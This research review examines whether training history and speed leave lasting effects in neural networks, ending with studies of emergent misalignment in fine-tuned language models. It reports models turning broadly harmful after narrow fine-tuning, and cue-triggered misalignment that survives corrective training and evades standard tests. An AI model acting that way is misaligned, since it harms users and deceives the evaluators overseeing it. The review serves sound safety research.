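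Early data can harm a network even when the data are sound. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on a random half of its CIFAR-10 training images until it stopped improving, then on all of them. With plain SGD, it reached 51.7% accuracy on unseen images, against 56.2% for a network that had all the images from the start. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, and the one that started with half the data had more training in total, so too little training doesn't explain the gap. A few epochs on the half set were enough to cause some damage. Logistic regression, a simple method whose loss has a single minimum, suffered no significant harm.

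The researchers then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some closed the gap, but only because the networks forgot what they had learned before. Those networks took as long to train as new ones, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights. This fits the experiments of Lyle and colleagues, who restored accuracy in similar networks by raising the learning rate a second time.

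Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before training on the larger dataset, they changed every weight θ to

θ(new) = λ · θ(old) + small random noise

with λ between 0 and 1. In a simple network with L layers, this multiplies the outputs by about λ^L. For λ = 0.6 and three layers, they shrink to 22% of their former size. The network usually still picks the same answers but is much less sure of them, so the old pictures contribute to the gradient again. Without this step, the new pictures produced much larger gradients than the old ones. With λ = 0.6, networks matched the accuracy of fresh ones and trained much faster. Adding noise without shrinking did not fully close the gap, and neither did an L2 penalty.

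In another experiment, the training set grew by 1,000 pictures at a time, and the network trained until it stopped improving after each addition. In a physical system, a change slow enough for the material to settle at every step should leave the fewest defects. Gradual change gave this network no protection, and the gap between it and one trained from scratch widened as more pictures arrived. The comparison with the two-step experiment isn't clean, because this network began with a much smaller set, and smaller first sets do more damage.

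### From easy to hard

A curriculum is a plan for the order in which a network sees its training examples, usually from easy to hard. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, worked out when such a plan should help a very simple network, the student, that learns to imitate another, the teacher. Only half of the inputs affect the teacher's answers. In easy examples, the irrelevant inputs are zero, and in hard ones they vary at random. Suppose the student has already copied the teacher's weights for the relevant inputs. From their formulas, its accuracy is then

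accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arcsin(1/√(1 + Δ · q))

where Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs and q is the ratio of the student's squared irrelevant weights to its squared relevant ones. With q = 1, the student gets every easy example right but only 75% of the hard ones (Δ = 1). Reducing q to 0.1 raises this to 90%.

When the student saw each example once, easy examples helped it find the relevant weights sooner but had little effect on the final result. The irrelevant inputs are always zero in easy examples, so these examples can't teach the student to ignore them. This probably explains why starting with hard examples worked best when the student's initial weights were large.

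When the student could revisit its examples until it stopped improving, the order made no difference at all. The loss had a single minimum, which depended only on the last set of examples. To make the early phase count, Saglietti and colleagues had to add a spring that pulled the weights W toward their values W₁ at the end of that phase:

new loss = loss on the current examples + (γ/2) · |W − W₁|²

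With a spring of suitable strength γ, the curriculum then gave a large improvement. Deep networks have many minima, so a curriculum could have a lasting effect on them without a spring. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studied a more complex network and found that a curriculum let it reach the best solution from a wider range of starting weights. The benefit depended on using the curriculum at the right stage of learning, and it vanished when the data were very noisy.

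Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested curricula on more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked the pictures by difficulty and presented them in easy-first, hard-first or random order. A pacing function set how many pictures were available at each step. One of its settings, a, is a kind of ramp time, measured as the fraction of training that passes before the network has access to all the pictures. In runs of 35,200 steps, they varied the ramp from 352 steps (a = 0.01) to 28,160 (a = 0.8), and in some runs the network never received the full set.

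No combination of order and pace did significantly better than ordinary training, which makes all the pictures available at once and is therefore the fastest possible ramp. Hard-first training changed which pictures the networks learned first but barely affected the best final accuracies. This is limited evidence against an effect of speed, because Wu and colleagues compared the best results for each order and so could have missed a harmful pace. They also didn't look for an abrupt transition during the ramp.

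| Conditions | Source | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clean images | Wu and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Very short training (352 or 1,760 steps) | Wu and colleagues | Easy-first helps |
| 20–80% of labels scrambled | Wu and colleagues | Easy-first helps, partly by leaving out the bad labels |
| Each example seen once, many irrelevant inputs | Saglietti and colleagues | Easy-first learns faster |
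| The same, with large starting weights | Saglietti and colleagues | Hard-first does best |
| Single minimum, training until it stops improving | Saglietti and colleagues | None |

Order can have a much larger effect if it repeats exactly. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on addition-table-style arithmetic modulo 9,973, using only 0.3% of the possible examples. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on unseen examples within 659 epochs. With a new shuffle every epoch, accuracy was still 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, and another structured order prevented learning entirely. The effect comes from the curvature of the loss. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for two batches and H_A and H_B their curvatures, swapping the batches changes the final weights by about

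η² · (H_B · g_A − H_A · g_B)

Under random shuffling, these small differences point in different directions and mostly cancel. Over 10,000 swaps they add up to about 100 times a single difference, whereas under a consistent order they could add up to 10,000 times. LeDoux used the special orders throughout training, so the comparison doesn't test whether an early order would leave a mark after shuffling resumed.

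### Changing the mix in language models

Language models seem to pass through similar stages whatever the order of their data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared several data orders and found that they mainly changed which texts a model saw at each stage. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found the same broad changes at similar times in models that differed only in data order. However, data order may have caused slightly more variation than the random starting weights did.

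Larger changes in the data do leave marks. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion weights ended with a higher loss on English when they trained first on other material, such as code or mathematics, than when they trained first on English. By contrast, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that models quickly lost their skill with artificial data after an abrupt switch to natural language. Keeping 5% of every batch artificial prevented this, even though the total compute spent on artificial data was the same. The two results are compatible because a network can forget what it learned early and still be worse at learning what comes next.

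A few teams have looked at the speed of the switch itself. *FRAME* (2025) found that switching directly between stages made performance fluctuate, and smoothed the change with an S-shaped curve,

share of old data = 1 / (1 + exp(a · (p − 0.5)))

where p is the fraction of training completed. The setting a determines the ramp time. The share of old data falls from 90% to 10% over 44% of the run if a = 10, but over only 4.4% if a = 100. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) used three types of pacing function to move from easy to hard text. To look for lasting flaws with such curves, researchers would need to give all the models the same further training on the final mix.

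The closest test of speed is in *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new language model. While the learning rate was constant, its developers changed the data mix gradually instead of all at once. In a model with 16 billion weights, this raised the overall score by about 0.5 points for the same amount of text. This fits the idea that fast changes do harm, but the gain is small and the test compared only two speeds. The developers attribute the gain to fewer spikes in the loss and less forgetting, neither of which requires a phase transition. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) also recommends gradual changes, especially when some weights are fixed and the others have to absorb the whole shift, but it describes its evidence for this as thin.

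### Similar accuracy, different internal signals

A network's history can survive in several places. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, sort them by how long they last. The influence of momentum, for example, has a half-life of

log(0.5) / log(β)

steps, or about seven if β, the strength of the momentum, is 0.9. Marks that last for thousands of steps must therefore be stored elsewhere, usually in the weights.

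Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested how long such marks last. Pairs of small networks started with identical weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. One network in each pair trained on the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order and a constant learning rate. Mutlu compared their internal signals in two layers with CKA, a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match:

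history score = 1 − (CKA in one layer + CKA in the other) / 2

Within 10,000 steps, both networks in 16 of the 20 pairs reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their average history score was still 0.139. In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 steps, or about 128 passes through the data, so the difference showed no sign of fading. It also appeared when both phases used all ten digits and differed only in the orientation of the pictures. Switching to an activation function that lets units keep learning when their input is negative lowered the score in all five pairs tested.

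These differences pass the test of persistence, at least for as long as Mutlu trained the networks, but not the behavioral test, because neither history produced an identifiable fault. The networks disagreed on about 3% of the pictures and each was wrong on about 1.5%, so they appear to have made a similar number of mistakes on mostly different pictures. New classifiers trained on the internal signals with 500 examples of each digit also did almost equally well for both histories. Even the disagreement may not come from the order of the tasks, since the experiment had no pairs with the same history but different shuffles. The switches between tasks were always abrupt, so the experiment didn't test the effect of speed.

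### Intervening before an abrupt gain in syntax

Early interventions can also change how a later transition unfolds. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, its loss dropped sharply. Some of its attention heads, the parts that link words to one another, suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

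The researchers added a penalty to the loss for attention between related words,

loss = usual loss + λ · (attention between related words)

with λ = 0.001, and removed it at different times. With the penalty in place, the model began to develop another strategy at around step 6,000, apparently using the general content of more distant words. The effect of removing the penalty depended on whether this change had already begun.

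| When the penalty ended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Step 3,000, before the other strategy appeared | The gain in syntax came sooner and was larger |
| Around step 6,000, during the change | The worst results on every measure of quality |
| Well after the change | No sudden gain in syntax, but limited damage to overall quality |
| Never | No sudden gain, and 67% on the grammar test at 100,000 steps, against 74% normally |

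At 100,000 steps, the model released at step 3,000 had a slightly lower loss than an ordinary one (1.75 against 1.77), but by 300,000 steps both were at 1.55. Its predictions still differed from an ordinary model's slightly more than two ordinary models' predictions usually differ. As in Mutlu's experiment, a difference lasted without an obvious fault. Models released later had worse results at 100,000 steps, and the pattern was similar when each was measured 50,000 steps after its release. Chen and colleagues suggest that this damage might be permanent, but it might also fade with longer training, as the early model's advantage did.

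This is some of the best evidence that a network is unusually sensitive during an abrupt change. It resembles the simulated line of balls and valleys, where small kicks near the critical point determined the final pattern of kinks. But Chen and colleagues varied only when they removed the penalty, and always removed it in a single step. Removing it gradually, over a few hundred steps in some runs and several thousand in others, would show whether a slower passage through the same change does less damage.

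## Do fine-tuned language models show the effect in alignment-relevant behavior?

Fine-tuning can make a well-behaved language model broadly harmful, sometimes within a short stretch of training, and later correction may not undo all of the damage. But in the one experiment that compared several learning-rate schedules for this change, the choice of schedule made almost no difference. Another experiment found that a model's training history had a lasting effect, but that experiment didn't vary the speed of the change.

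### Networks as crystals

The forum post *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?* applies the metal analogy to the behavior of AI systems. It starts from shard theory, which describes a trained network as a collection of drives, or "shards", that are active in different situations. The post treats shards as crystal grains and predicts inconsistent behavior at the boundaries between them. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, might work by exploiting those boundaries. The post's glossary pairs annealing with "careful training" and quenching with "fast training" or "aggressive fine-tuning".

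The author put the average certainty of the claims at 60–75%, and a character in the post's dialogue calls it an open question whether the predictions hold up. Commenters doubted that solid-state physics applies directly to neural networks. They pointed out that crystals need a pattern that repeats over long distances, and knowledge doesn't obviously have one. A crystal also grows by using up the material around it, whereas the same fact can belong to several bodies of knowledge at once.

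The glossary lists the learning rate as the temperature, so aggressive fine-tuning at a high learning rate should count as heating rather than quenching. Elsewhere it lists fine-tuning as reheating. The same training run could create boundaries or remove them, depending on which entry we use. The post also doesn't define the space in which two shards would be neighbors.

### Two paths through preference training

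Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran an experiment with paths labeled "quench" and "anneal". It used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on human preferences. Each training example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point:

m = log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

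Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives. Training increases m, and each example pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to

β / (1 + e^(βm))

where β is a setting that the engineer chooses. At the start, m is zero and the fraction 1/(1 + e^(βm)) is 0.5. By m = 100, it has dropped to 0.27 if β is 0.01, and to 0.12 if β is 0.02. In the standard account, a larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point. Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", although one of the paper's own hypotheses assumes the standard account.

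Pollanen first trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, at 13 values of β. The logic score measured how much more likely the model was to give the right answer than the wrong one on three reasoning problems. In the main series of runs, the score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Near these values, the result also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

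The next experiment compared two ways of reaching β = 0.01. The "quench" ran for 200 steps at that value, while the "anneal" ran for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The table shows averages over five seeds, and higher scores are better.

| Skill | "Quench" | "Anneal" | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a required format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
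| Resisting a user's false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

A logic score of +0.29 means that the model gave each token of the right answer, on average, about 1.3 times the probability it gave each token of the wrong one. At −0.12, it gave the tokens of the wrong answer a slightly higher probability. A second test, the Wilcoxon test, gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs, which means that the "anneal" did worse with every seed. Still, the evidence comes from three problems and five seeds, and a run at β = 0.01 in the main series scored only +0.04.

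Both paths ended with 200 steps at β = 0.01, so the difference is an example of hysteresis. It isn't evidence about speed, because the "anneal" changed β in a single jump and the "quench" never changed it. The "anneal" also had twice as many steps in total, so overtraining alone might explain the lower scores. A run of 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have tested for overtraining, and a gradual change from 0.02 to 0.01 would have tested the effect of speed.

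The labels also don't fit the physics well. β doesn't measure random noise, and in the standard account, lowering it lets the model move further from its starting point. The result is evidence against the simple advice to start with a high β and lower it, but it doesn't show whether real annealing helps.

Pollanen varied the learning rate only in LLaMA-2-7B, a different model whose logic score had stayed negative throughout. The score never became positive across a twentyfold range of learning rates, tested with one seed at three values of β. Since this model had shown no abrupt change in logic, the test can't be used to judge how training speed affects such a change.

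### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which a model fine-tuned to answer programming requests with insecure code then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is a form of misgeneralization, because the model learned something much broader than its examples required.

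Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative paper on physics and learning, summarizes two studies from 2025. Turner and colleagues found that models learned a direction for misalignment, a particular change in their weights, within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the behavior changed well after the size of the gradient peaked.

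Turner and colleagues used a very small version of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest case, the addition is the product of two lists of numbers. To find a sudden turn in one of these lists, v, they compared its position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

cos = (v(t−5) − v(t)) · (v(t+5) − v(t)) / (|v(t−5) − v(t)| · |v(t+5) − v(t)|)

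A value of −1 means that training is moving in a straight line, 0 means a right-angle turn and +1 means a complete reversal.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the turn in a model with 14 billion weights, using examples of risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked at around step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behavior. The spike also didn't return when they realigned the model and misaligned it again. In this model, at least, a sudden turn in the weights was a poor guide to when the behavior would change.

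The lag that Arnold and Lörch found resembles the delay in the Kibble–Zurek mechanism, but it could have other causes. The model may learn different things at different times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior and worsened last, after changes in style and persona. The way researchers count bad answers can also make a gradual change look late and sudden. Rao and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as misaligned only if another model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a drop from 90 to 40 wouldn't have changed their count.

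### Does a gentler schedule help?

The most direct test of the learning-rate schedule is by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. Some runs had a warmup of 5, 30 or 80 steps followed by a cosine schedule, with or without restarts that raised the rate again. In others, the rate cycled up and down in one of three patterns.

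The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A schedule that froze in extra misalignment should have produced such a pair, because its model would behave worse without having learned the bad advice any better. The largest gap in alignment score within these pairs was about 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4 points on the largest sets, which had 200 and 320 questions. Most of the gap on the small set was therefore probably noise. Training loss was a much better guide to behavior. The better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved on other questions, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.8 on the largest sets.

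This is evidence against a large effect of the schedule, though it covers only one model and one kind of bad advice. The experiment also wasn't designed around the moment when misalignment appears, so schedules that were very different overall may have changed the learning rate at similar speeds at that point.

Schreiber and Goldstein seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate and compared it with a version fine-tuned on secure code. The gap between the two on a ten-point alignment scale shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

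However, the shorter steps at a lower learning rate may explain the whole improvement. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints while fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, and misalignment appeared consistently in only two of them. In the runs where it appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, alignment was nearly unchanged at step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. Stopping at step 8 preserved 93% of the coding skill. GPT-4o at the low rate may likewise have learned the task without reaching the later stage where misalignment appears. The GPT-4o experiment included only one reduced rate. Testing speed itself would have required about 33 times as many training steps, so that the weights could move as far as they did at the default rate.

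Early stopping worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training, and stopping early enough to prevent this always lost more than 10% of the task performance. Medical advice is closely related to questions about harm and safety, so the models may not be able to learn to give reckless medical advice without also changing their answers to those questions.

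Longer training can also increase misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that a method for preventing emergent misalignment worked for one pass through the data, but that misalignment returned with further passes. The longer runs used a constant learning rate and the short runs a falling one, but the paper doesn't compare the two schedules. Slowing a schedule by adding steps could backfire, as with the networks that lost accuracy long after grokking.

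Another finding gives reason to doubt that slower training would help. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than bad behavior confined to one subject. Slow annealing favors stable solutions with low loss. If broad misalignment is one of these, slower training would tend to reach it too, much as it might favor memorization in Tian's arithmetic networks.

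### Can later training remove it?

On ordinary tests, emergent misalignment often disappears quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when they covered a different subject from the original bad answers. The paper cautions that this may not apply to other kinds of misaligned behavior.

Rao and colleagues at first found an even faster recovery and what looked like hysteresis, but both were largely due to the length of the answers in their dataset. Misaligned answers dropped sharply after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

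Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that lasts longer but is harder to detect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when asked to respond in the form of a Python string, even after training on all 10,000 examples.

This flaw survives a lot of corrective training, and a user could encounter it. It is the kind of inconsistency between situations that the crystal post predicts. Speed probably isn't the cause, though, because the same flaw appeared when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start, with no switch between them. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22% of questions that came with the code-like instruction. Without the instruction, the figure stayed below 0.4%, even with up to 90%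 insecure code.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

The model behaves well or badly depending on whether a cue from its training data is present. Ordinary chat rarely contains that cue, so training on it provides little signal to change how the model behaves when the cue appears. The bad behavior can therefore persist without a barrier, much like the image classifier's reliance on a patch. Training on corrective examples that contain the cue would be a more promising remedy than slowing the schedule.

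### Warnings before a transition

If the speed of training did matter near a transition, engineers would need to know when one was coming. Critical slowing down could provide a warning, because fluctuations grow as recovery slows. In the simplest model, a ball that random kicks keep moving in a valley,

recovery time = 1/k

variance of the ball's position = D/k

where k is the strength of the force that returns the ball to the bottom and D measures the strength of the kicks. If k falls tenfold near a continuous transition, the recovery time and the variance both grow tenfold. Someone watching the fluctuations could notice this before the ball moves to a new valley.

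Hennick and Corlouer (2026) developed a warning signal for phase transitions in neural networks, according to Truong. They calculate a quantity modeled on heat capacity, which in physics often peaks at a transition. Their method is meant for continuous transitions. A first-order transition may give no such warning, because it can happen while the old state is still stable.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a jump in a small model that writes one character at a time, and interprets it as first-order. The number of correct words had begun to vary less than chance would predict, but this regularity briefly disappeared around the jump. The paper suggests that similar word statistics could warn of new abilities in larger models, but leaves this to future work.

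*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) studied text that partly trained models produced at different sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. From around training step 100, text produced at intermediate temperatures took longer to settle into a steady pattern. This slowing happens as the model writes, so it doesn't predict a change in training.

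The gradient peak that Arnold and Lörch observed is the most obvious candidate for a warning of emergent misalignment. It may not be reliable, since Rao and colleagues saw no clear spike in their model except one around step 200, which they considered spurious.

Nobody appears to have slowed training in response to any of these signals and checked whether the model behaved better. It also isn't clear that slowing down would be the right response to emergent misalignment. Unlike in a solidifying metal, where only the defects are unwanted, the new state is itself the flaw, so a slower transition would still lead to it. A warning would be more useful as a signal to stop training or change the data.

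Slowing down makes more sense when a model is acquiring behavior that its developers want. Truong proposes an experiment that could show whether such moments are special: apply the same small dose of alignment training at different checkpoints and measure how long its effect lasts. Truong predicts that the duration will change abruptly at the transition. The experiment would vary when the dose is given, so testing the effect of training speed would also require spreading the dose over different numbers of steps.
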